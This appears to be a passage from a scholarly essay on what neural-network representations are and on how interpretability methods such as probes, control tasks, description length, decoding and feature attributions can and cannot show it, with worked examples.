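Another problem is that history can seem irrelevant to what a system can do. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of a person. This duplicate, Swampman, would behave just like the original, but he has no ancestors, so on a strict evolutionary theory his thoughts are about nothing. Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but argues that they would acquire it as he learned from feedback. On Shea's theory, learning as well as evolution can give a system a function. A state represents a property if the correlation between them helps explain how the system performs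 that function. Landau and Keren conclude that lacking an evolutionary history need not prevent language models from having states with content.

If training a network counts as learning in this sense, training records are evidence about content. A high first activation for a sarcastic review is a mistake if the engineers trained the film-review classifier to match star ratings, because the classifier's success then depends on how well the activation correlates with approval, but it is correct if they trained the classifier to count words of praise. To find out which applies, an auditor would have to look at the labels and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Like Swampman, a file of random numbers that happened to match the trained weights would lack the history that this view requires for content.

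Language models have a more complicated history. As Harding notes, they usually go through pre-training and fine-tuning, which have different objectives, and users then prompt them to do tasks they weren't trained to do. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, questions whether training is the kind of learning that creates representational functions. It adds that even if training does create them, a model's states may represent only how people represent the world, because the training data consist of texts and photographs that people made.

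Suppose most texts give the wrong year for the opening of a bridge. A model that predicts the wrong year has succeeded at predicting text. To argue that its internal state misrepresents the bridge, we would want evidence that some stage of training rewarded getting the facts right. Harding reports a related suggestion from Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning can give models tasks that involve the world.

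### What lies outside the network

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. When people there say "water", they refer to that liquid, even if their internal states match those of someone on Earth. Externalists conclude that what a system represents depends partly on its surroundings.

A network could be trained to forecast tomorrow's temperature from the readings of a weather station in Oslo. If a station in Bergen had supplied exactly the same readings, training could have produced exactly the same weights, but the forecasts would have been about Bergen. Every activation and the result of every intervention would be the same, so evidence of whether the network represents Oslo's temperature or Bergen's has to come from outside the network, such as records of where the data came from.

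Chalmers suggests that interpretability researchers could deal with this by including facts about the environment in their evidence, or by restricting themselves to narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. As a compromise, they could describe a model's state as being about "the clear liquid around here" when they don't know which liquid that is. Little would be lost for most purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to know why a forecast is too high doesn't need to know which city it is for.

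### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan rejects these theories' shared assumption that there is a special relation between a state and what it represents. In the *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan writes that a scientific theory of vision describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the algorithm and neurons that carry it out, and how its states correlate with the animal's normal environment. One such mechanism takes in light intensities and computes how fast they change across an image. Egan argues that a description of this kind is enough to explain why the mechanism helps an animal see. For Egan, calling one of its states a representation of an edge is a gloss, an informal description that lets scientists classify the mechanism's runs as accurate or mistaken.

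According to Egan, the right way to describe what the frog represents depends on what one is trying to explain. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its ecosystem, "food" suits an account of how snapping keeps the frog alive, and "small dark moving thing" suits an account of how the mechanism works.

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, takes a similar approach and asks what scientists gain from talking about representation. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculation. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin that slides in a slot, as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. This description helps them model how the gears work, whether or not the pin represents the moon in any deeper sense.

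For a trained network, the weights supply the computation that Egan's account requires, and the training data supply many of the correlations. The choice of gloss then depends on the researcher's purpose. An engineer debugging the film-review classifier may say that its first activation represents words of praise, while a studio using the classifier to gauge opinion may say that the same activation represents approval, and on Egan's view the two need not disagree.

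Her view assumes there is a fact about which function a system computes. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, raises cases where this too seems indeterminate. Consider a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the circuit computes "and". If it stands for "false", the same circuit computes "or", since its output is then false only when both inputs are false. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) also objects to her view, arguing that content has an explanatory role of its own in some areas of neuroscience. Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, argues that if a science studies only causal relations, its failure to find representational ones is not evidence against them.

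Egan seems right that scientists with different aims can describe the frog's state differently. But a frog that eats only pellets will starve however they describe its state, and a teleological theorist can cite this as a reason to think that some mistakes don't depend on anyone's purposes.

### Tests for language models

Harding stays neutral between most of these theories and turns her three conditions into experiments. To test the information condition, she uses a probe's average cross-entropy loss on new inputs. If Z is the property and h the activation vector, their mutual information is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z|h). For a property with two equally common values, H(Z) is 1 bit, so an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows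 that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher changes the activations so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give almost the same answers. If the model uses that information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent and "are" at 1 per cent. If it uses the information that "man" is singular, removing that information should move both probabilities closer to 50 per cent. A shift to "was" at 99 per cent and "were" at 1 per cent might make the prediction worse, but the model would still treat the subject as singular.

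To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activations so that the probes move towards the correct answer, and checks whether the output improves. The result depends on the choice of task. If the sarcastic film review has activations (3, 1, 0), it gets a score of 2 and a favourable verdict, although the writer hated the film. Reducing the first activation to 0 changes the score to −1. This improves the output if the task is to match star ratings, in which case the activation had misrepresented the writer's approval, but worsens it if the task is to report whether praise outnumbers complaint. Harding accepts that her notion of representation is relative to a task. She stipulates the task to avoid the dispute over how a model's states come to be about the world.

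Researchers cannot check every possible probe or hold every other property constant. Harding therefore treats her tests as ideals to approximate, for example by training several probes and comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size.

Yetman proposes four jointly sufficient conditions for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He leaves out misrepresentation and doesn't require success. A driver who consistently holds a map the wrong way round will get lost, but is still using a map. The analogy is weaker for activations, because a map gets its content from the people who drew it, regardless of how the driver uses it. Nobody gives an activation its content in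 this way, so theorists look to training or successful use for a standard of correctness.

Yetman mainly argues against the idea that language models work like look-up tables, retrieving memorised outputs for familiar inputs. His best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules. It made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. After the team retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time in games drawn from the whole tree. A table of memorised sequences could not have covered the missing games. Yetman stresses that good behaviour alone does not establish that there is a representation, so he also relies on later work in which researchers decoded the board state from the model's activations and changed its moves by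 altering those activations.

Another of his examples shows how a model can capture a structure that does not fix any content. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 pairs of colour codes and colour names, then asked it to name new codes. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time. This rose to 36 per cent when they rotated the whole set of codes, which gave each name a new code but kept the distances between colours the same, and fell to 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairs at random. The model could evidently use the relations between colours. But those relations were the same before and after the rotation, so they could not determine which code was red without the examples in the prompt.

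Yetman leaves open what determines a representation's content and whether language models represent the world or only text. His conditions also don't settle what the frog's neural firing represents, because the firing carries information about flies, food and small dark moving things, and in the pond it helps produce robust behaviour towards all three.

### From concepts to attitudes

A researcher could know which concepts are active in a model without knowing what the model is doing with them. Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He uses the term propositional interpretability for the attempt to find such propositions and a system's attitudes to them. Its long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's most important attitudes, with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of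 chess."

The project descends from a thought experiment in David Lewis's 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation". Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing about his mind, and having to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Donald Davidson's earlier version restricted the interpreter to behaviour. Lewis also allowed internal facts, so his version is a closer model for interpretability. He admitted that nobody could know a person so completely, but researchers can come close with a network. According to Chalmers, they lack a complete theory of how such facts determine attitudes. With that theory and full knowledge of the system and its environment, one could work out the system's attitudes, which the weak version of the inobservability thesis allows.

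Chalmers sorts existing theories of representation by whether they appeal to a state's causes or its effects. Theories based on causes work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on effects handle abstract concepts better but often fail to settle exactly what a state represents, so many philosophers now combine the two approaches. Interpretability methods divide the same way, with probing relying on what correlates with a state and intervention on the state's effects.

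Most of these methods find concepts more easily than propositions. One exception is work by Feng and colleagues, who trained probes to detect names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to detect which name the model had bound to which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." Goals are harder to probe for, because training the probe requires examples in which the researcher already knows the model's goal. Not every learned feature stands for a concept. A feature that is active when a model flatters its user may mark a disposition to flatter, without the model representing flattery.

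Chalmers argues that even if AI systems have no minds, and so no attitudes in the ordinary sense, researchers can define a broader notion of attitude that applies to them. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal without believing or wanting anything. This broader notion makes attitudes easier to attribute to a model, but attributing one is a weaker claim than saying the model has a belief.

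### Is "representation" the right word?

The philosopher Rosa Cao worries about equating what neuroscientists call representation with mental representation. Poldrack explains that neuroscientists generally use the word for a systematic relationship between neural activity and features of the world. This requires little more than that the activity carry information about those features. Cao asks for more, saying in a passage Yetman quotes that changing a representation should change later behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content".

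Poldrack thinks that artificial networks have genuine representations. A photograph of his cat contains about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, so the number of possible images of that size is 256 to the power of about 1.5 million, far too many for any system to memorise a response to each. He concludes that anything that recognises objects reliably must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world. This is a good argument that such systems carry and use structured information. It does not settle what their states are about, since a detector of small dark moving things in a pond also exploits the structure of its environment.

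Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, is more sceptical. He argues that deep networks are highly idealised models. Their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but there is no good reason to think that their internal units and weights generally do. In this respect they resemble some scientific models of fluids, which consist of points on a grid that follow simple rules. These models reproduce the overall flow, but their individual points and connections don't correspond to parts of a real fluid. In a simple regression, by contrast, nearly every variable stands for something that researchers have measured.

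Duede's conclusion is compatible with Harding's and Yetman's accounts, because he sets aside the question of what activations do inside the network. His conclusion also depends on the available evidence, which can change. The decodable board in Othello-GPT is evidence against it for one small model. For large models, the evidence is mixed. Chalmers reports that a language model judged just under half of the entries in the dictionary with the Golden Gate Bridge entry to be interpretable.

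Researchers can test the three conditions without first settling these disputes, but no single family of methods covers them all.

| Method | Does the activation carry information about the property? | Does the model use that information? | Can the activation misrepresent the property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Yes, if the probe succeeds on new inputs | Not tested | Finds possible errors, but the mistake may be the probe's |
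| Feature attribution | Not tested, because the scores are for parts of the input | Tests only whether the output depends on a part of the input | Not tested |
| Activation analysis | Partly, by showing which inputs go with high activations | Not tested | Finds possible errors, such as other bridges activating the Golden Gate Bridge entry |
| Intervention | Not by itself; usually needs a probe or learned feature to select what to change | Yes, if other properties stay nearly constant and the output changes in the expected way | Yes, if correcting the activation improves the output, given a choice of task |

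## What does a successful probe show?

Probing tests only the first of the three conditions for representation, that the activations carry information about the property. High accuracy depends on the labels and the probe as well as on the network, so it is less direct evidence of that information than it seems.

### Training a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. Their labelled inputs were 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word carries one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They ran the sentences through ELMo without changing its weights and recorded the first layer's activation vector for each word. This gave them about 950,000 vectors of 1,024 activations, each paired with a tag. They then trained a linear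 classifier, which computes the probability of tag k as

p(k | h) = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

Here h is the word's activation vector, and each tag has its own list of 1,024 weights, w_k, and a constant, b_k. The probe computes one score per tag, and the formula turns the 45 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two tags, this would be logistic regression. Training adjusts the probe's 46,125 weights and constants to make the correct tags as probable as possible. On new sentences, the probe chose the right tag for 97.2 per cent of words.

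Testing on new sentences matters because a linear probe with 1,024 inputs can fit any labelling of 1,025 vectors, unless the vectors happen to line up in a special way. But new sentences mostly contain words from the training sentences, so a probe that has learned to call "table" a noun will usually be right again, even if it ignores the context. Ravichander and colleagues guarded against this by choosing test sentences whose key words, such as the main verb when they probed for tense, did not occur in the probe's training sentences.

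### Information the network cannot help having

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic problem. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of I(T;R), the mutual information between a property T, such as a word's part of speech, and the network's activations R. But the network computes R from the sentence S and nothing else. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing can lose information but never add any, so

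I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S)

A model computes its activations R from a sentence S, so by the data-processing inequality, R can't contain more information about a grammatical property T than S does (I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S)). If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, so the inequality also holds in reverse and the two quantities are equal. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the input sentence, just as a letter in a fixed cipher contains everything the original does, however hard it is to read.

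The assumption that no two sentences share their activations is reasonable for vectors with hundreds of entries. It fails for very small layers, such as the three units of the film-review classifier, where many different reviews could produce (3, 1, 2). A probe on such a small layer can show whether information has survived. Information nearly always survives in a large language model, and also in a large network with random weights.

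Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to measure the information in a representation should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weak probe underestimates how much is there. But a perfect probe would measure how much information a sentence contains about its grammar, which is a fact about the language and not about BERT.

Their experiments show that real probes measure how easily a property can be extracted from a model's vectors, given the training data. They trained probes for parts of speech in eleven languages, both on a multilingual version of BERT and on fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. The fastText probe left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and the BERT probe left 0.23, so BERT's use of context gained only 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven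 languages, the BERT probe did slightly worse than the fastText probe. BERT's vectors can't hold less information, since in principle they identify the word and hence its fastText vector, so the tag must have been harder to extract from them with the sentences used for training.

On this view, the interesting question is how easily a decoder can extract a property. Ease matters because the later parts of a network also have to extract whatever they use, and they have limited means of doing so. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying ease of extraction but don't offer a way to measure it. Counting the probe's layers isn't enough, because a probe with a single large hidden layer can represent an enormous range of functions.

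### Did the probe do the work?

Hewitt and Liang had already proposed a way to measure how much the probe itself contributes to its accuracy. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as a past-tense verb wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. ELMo's training gave it no information about the tags, so a probe that succeeds on this control task must have memorised which word goes with which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

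| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and more than 20 points on the random one, so its slight advantage may well come from a greater capacity to memorise. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both tasks.

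Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although people also have to memorise much of what they know about words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) evaluates a method that prompts the model itself for the label. The method reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it the least selective in the comparison. It had appeared to be the most selective in a different test. The problem seems to be the assumption that a network cannot encode the answers to a control task. The random tags depend only on the word, and language models encode which word they are processing.

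Barez and colleagues still presented selectivity as a baseline check in 2026, and researchers have adapted it to newer problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers patch it into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. As one control, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the average margin was 0.284 for the Llama model and 0.263 for the Qwen model. This control is more informative than random tags because it tests whether position alone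 explains the probes' success.

### Measuring effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluated probes by the length of a message instead of by accuracy. A sender who has the activation vectors and their labels must transmit the labels, in as few bits as possible, to a receiver who has only the vectors.

In one version, the sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without any prediction, which takes log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

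L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y | h)

The sum runs over all the later labels, and p(y | h) is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct one.

Message length can differ between two probes that end up equally accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 vectors, a property with two values, and a first block of 100 labels that takes 100 bits to send. If the probe then gives every remaining label a probability of 0.93, each takes about 0.105 bits, and the whole message takes about 194. For a second property, the probe might stay at 0.5 until it has seen 500 labels and then reach 0.93, so the message takes about 552 bits. The first property has a simpler or stronger relation to the activations, so the probe needs fewer examples to learn it.

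Voita and Titov applied the measure to ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7 per cent). But the message was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). In the next layer, the message was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones.

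Message length was also more stable than accuracy. On the lowest layer, accuracy ranked the random task above the real one in eight of ten versions of the probe, while message length never did. Accuracy's ranking of ELMo's two upper layers also changed with the random seed used in training. A second way of computing the length, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results. It also removed units the probe didn't need, and probes for real tags kept far fewer units in their later layers than probes for random tags did.

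Description length therefore measures how easily information can be extracted, relative to a particular kind of probe and training method. Such a probe may easily extract information that is hard for the network itself to extract or that the network never uses.

### Easy to extract and never needed

Ravichander and colleagues showed, for both tense and grammatical number, that networks can encode a property that is useless for their task. When they trained networks only on sentence pairs with singular subjects, a probe could still tell singular from plural subjects in other sentences 76 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 82 per cent for networks trained without the restriction.

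It is hard to be certain what a task on real text requires, so the researchers also built an artificial task. A network received two strings of letters and had to decide whether both began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random later position in half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect its presence from the network's activations with accuracy well above chance.

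Shrinking the network reduced the probe's accuracy, while the network's accuracy on its own task stayed about the same. Making the probe larger did not consistently help. Networks with spare capacity seem to let irrelevant information through. Neither selectivity nor description length can correct for this, because the information really is in the network and may be easy to extract.

Ravichander and colleagues add that a probe cannot distinguish the property the researcher has in mind from others correlated with it. If every sentence about the past in a dataset also contained a date, a probe for tense might be detecting dates.

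### A channel that carries no signal

Even when a probe is accurate and selective, its weights can mislead. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. Channel 1 picks up a brain signal s plus interference d from the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up the heartbeat alone. If s and d are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, there are four equally likely cases:

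| Signal s | Heartbeat d | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Channel 1 records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. A reading of 0 on channel 1 therefore doesn't determine the signal. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best decoder has weights (1, −1). Someone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would conclude that the signal is equally strong in both channels, but channel 2 contains none of it and has a large weight only because subtracting it removes the heartbeat.

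Haufe and colleagues distinguish the decoder's weights, which they call a filter, from the activation pattern, which shows how strongly each channel expresses the signal. Here the pattern consists of each channel's covariance with s. Since all the averages are zero, each covariance is the mean of the channel times s over the four cases. Channel 1 gives (2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1 and channel 2 gives (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0, so the pattern is (1, 0).

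For a decoder with a single output, the general formula for the pattern is a = Σw / var(ŝ), where w is the filter, Σ is the channels' covariance matrix, and ŝ is the decoder's output. In the example, the rows of Σ are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and var(ŝ) is 1, which again gives (1, 0). The filter and pattern are proportional when the channels are uncorrelated, which almost never happens in brain data.

The film-review classifier has the same weights on its first two activations as the heartbeat decoder, 1 and −1, so the weights alone could not distinguish the two. The classifier's first two units both carry information about sentiment, one through praise and the other through complaint. If a favourable verdict counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as −1, the covariances of their activations with the verdict in the four reviews are also 1 and −1.

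In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a channel that was practically uncorrelated with the experimental condition received twice the weight of a channel with a correlation of 0.83. They point out that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. An interpretability researcher who lists the units with the largest probe weights as the ones that encode a property makes the same mistake. The pattern is a better guide, but it is still a correlation and reflects any confounds in the labels.

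### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists train classifiers on brain recordings in much the same way, and call the method multivariate pattern analysis. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if information can be decoded from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They use "representation" to mean just a state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information.

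A serious argument supports the dictum. If the brain uses a code, some part of it must decode that code. Many models of neural coding assume that a neuron does this by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier can extract the information, the brain should be able to as well. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Rogier Kievit even define information as explicitly represented when a linear combination of neural activities can read it out.

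Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy, meaning that they exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. One of their examples is the primary visual cortex, which is known to represent the orientation of lines. Classifiers can be used to decode the tilt of a striped pattern from brain scans, but each point in a scan averages over a region wider than the columns of cells that code for orientation. Researchers disagree about why the decoding works. Classifiers may pick up an uneven sampling of the columns, a large-scale bias in the region's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus.

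Higher decoding accuracy does not reliably identify the region that represents a feature. Seymour and colleagues decoded the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65 per cent from area V5/MT+, which specialises in motion. Failure to decode information also does not show that a region lacks it. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of faces from scans of a region in monkeys, although recordings from single cells showed that the information was strongly present there. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* shows that decoding can also get the format wrong. In a simulation, its decoder recovered binary representations of numbers from their decimal features, because the two number systems map onto each other systematically.

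One could defend a narrower dictum that applies only when decoding also predicts behaviour. Williams and colleagues decoded a shape's category from two parts of the visual system. In one of them, the lateral occipital cortex, decoding succeeded only when people identified the shape correctly, which suggests that they relied on the information there. Ritchie and colleagues consider this evidence useful but insufficient, since a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. They prefer tests in which a psychological model predicts behaviour from the structure of the activity. For instance, two studies found that people categorised an object faster when its activity pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard model of decisions predicts.

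Their examples make a good case that decoding is an unreliable guide, but calling every use of it "false" may be too strong. The classifiers trained on the primary visual cortex did point to a property that the region represents. Decoding can therefore support a hypothesis, even if it isn't strong evidence on its own.

Poldrack describes encoding models as a remedy for correlated properties. An encoding model reverses the direction of prediction, using many candidate features at once to predict neural activity and estimating what each contributes beyond the others. Engelhard and colleagues used one on dopamine neurons in mice moving through a virtual maze, and found that the neurons responded to a much broader set of features than people had expected from earlier theories. The method can only separate features that the researcher includes.

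Some of this dispute matters less for artificial networks, because no scanner blurs the activations. The premise about linear decoding is also stronger, since units in artificial networks take weighted sums. If a linear probe can extract a property from a layer, a unit that takes input from that layer could too. This doesn't mean that any unit does, as the film-review classifier's unused third activation shows.

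### Outside the test set

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples from the same dataset as its training examples. This test cannot distinguish probes that agree on that dataset but disagree elsewhere. For the film-review classifier, a sentiment probe with weights (1, −1, 0) and a cut-off at zero sorts all four reviews correctly. So does a probe with weights (1, −1, 0.9), whose scores are 3.8, 2, −0.2 and −2. A new unfavourable review, full of slang, has activations (1, 3, 4). The first probe scores it −2, but the second scores it 1.6 and wrongly classifies it as favourable.

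*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this problem, called underspecification, as a main reason why probes and other predictive methods generalise poorly. When several explanations fit the data equally well, arbitrary details of the training procedure determine which one the researcher finds. The paper recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, for example by limiting the probe's capacity. Here, collecting unfavourable reviews with a lot of slang would have helped, but limiting capacity would not, because both probes are linear and equally simple.

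The paper distinguishes this from a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when researchers report that a concept is linearly decodable and conclude that the network computes it. More test data cannot fix that mismatch, which also affects recent work on reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) examines latent reasoning models, which feed activation vectors back into themselves instead of writing out reasoning steps. Earlier researchers had decoded what looked like intermediate results from these vectors and taken them as evidence of how the models reason.

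Aswal and colleagues compared two such models, Coconut and CODI, with controls, all built on a small version of GPT-2. One control had learned placeholder tokens in place of the feedback loop. On arithmetic problems, they passed the vectors through each model's own output layer and checked whether the resulting words matched steps in a written solution. The words matched more often in the control than in CODI. On problems about finding a path through a graph, Coconut seemed to consider several routes and then narrow them down, but the control without feedback showed the same pattern.

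The patterns were also a poor guide to what the models relied on. When the team removed the latent vectors, Coconut's accuracy fell only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent on the graph problems, where it had seemed to be searching, but from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent on arithmetic. The decoders detected real structure in the activations, but that structure wasn't specific to the mechanism researchers had inferred from it.

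### Where decoding is enough

The best case for probes rests on uses that don't require a claim about representation. A brain-computer interface, which lets a paralysed person control a cursor or communicate, has to recover the person's intention accurately. The weights (1, −1) in Haufe and colleagues' example are exactly right for that purpose, even though one channel contains only a heartbeat.

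A successful probe can also reveal a privacy risk. Suppose a company shares a model's activation vectors with other firms. If a probe can recover each writer's race from them, as Elazar and Goldberg's classifier often could, the leak matters whether or not the model uses that information. Probing can also help an engineer choose vectors as inputs for a second system. Ravichander and colleagues point out that the engineer can then ask what the vectors encode without knowing how that information got there.

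Probes can also suggest which directions in a language model to test by intervention, since there are too many to test them all. If researchers run those tests, a false lead wastes an experiment rather than producing a wrong conclusion.

A probe could also serve as an alarm that predicts when a model is about to give a wrong or harmful answer. Such an alarm can work by detecting something that only correlates with the error, so it matters little whether the model represents its mistake. But the correlation must hold for the requests users send next month, and a high score on held-out examples from last month's data is weak evidence that it will.

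## Do feature attributions show a model's reasons?

An alarm can predict a model's error without explaining it, but someone whose loan application a model rejected usually wants an explanation. Feature attribution is a common way to provide one. A lender could present the parts of the application with the highest attribution scores as the model's reasons.

### Four ways to score an input

Suppose a model f receives an input x with parts x₁ to x_p. Most attribution methods also need a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image or a form with every entry set to zero.

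The gradient method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each part, ∂f/∂x_j, at the actual input. Occlusion sets one part to its baseline value and records how much the output falls. Integrated gradients moves the whole input in a straight line from the baseline to x, averages the derivative along the way and multiplies it by the distance that part has moved:

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

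Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Starting from the baseline, one switches the parts to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch adds to the output. A part's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of parts that leaves out j, |S| is the number of parts in S, and f(S) is the output when the parts in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. SHAP, a popular version of the method, averages over baselines drawn from the training data.

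Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with a steady job or a guarantor. Its output is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is the same for a guarantor. An output of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. Maya has both a job and a guarantor, and the baseline is an applicant with neither.

The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 for Maya. Occlusion also gives 0, because the model would still approve her with only the guarantor. For integrated gradients, both inputs equal α along the line from the baseline, so the derivative is 1 − α, which averages ½. For Shapley values, whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets ½. The same calculations apply to x₂.

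The scores are easier to judge when compared with those for a stricter lender that requires both a job and a guarantor, so its model computes x₁x₂.

| Method | Question it answers | Either is enough | Both are required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change as this input moves slightly? | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Occlusion | How much would the output fall if this input alone went to its baseline value? | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
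| Integrated gradients | How much does this input contribute if all inputs move together from the baseline? | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Shapley values | How much does this input add on average, over all orders of switching inputs on? | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

If Maya asks why the first lender approved her, a good answer is that she has a job and a guarantor, and that either would have been enough. None of the four pairs of scores shows this. From two zeros, she could conclude that neither fact mattered, although she would have been refused if she had lacked both. From two halves, she could conclude that each fact contributed half, but the lender that requires both gets the same scores. If Maya is about to leave her job, she needs to know whether the lender requires both facts or just one. In this small case, someone with both the occlusion scores and the Shapley values could work that out.

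Shapley values also depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with a job but no guarantor, the output is 1 whichever inputs are switched, so both values are 0. That makes sense as a comparison between Maya and that applicant, because both get the same result. The network's weights are the same for both baselines, so inspecting them cannot show which comparison Maya had in mind.

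### The same score for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem applies generally to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if an input's score depends only on that input's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust them.

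Two more lenders might use models that give points for an applicant's existing credit limit. Both models give 40 points for a limit of zero. The first adds 10 points for every £1,000. The second adds 20 points per £1,000 up to £2,000, then takes off 10 for every further £1,000. An applicant with a limit of £3,000 gets 70 points from either model. With a baseline of zero, any complete attribution method must therefore give the credit limit a score of +30 for both models. But raising the limit to £4,000 would take the applicant to 80 points with the first lender and 60 with the second.

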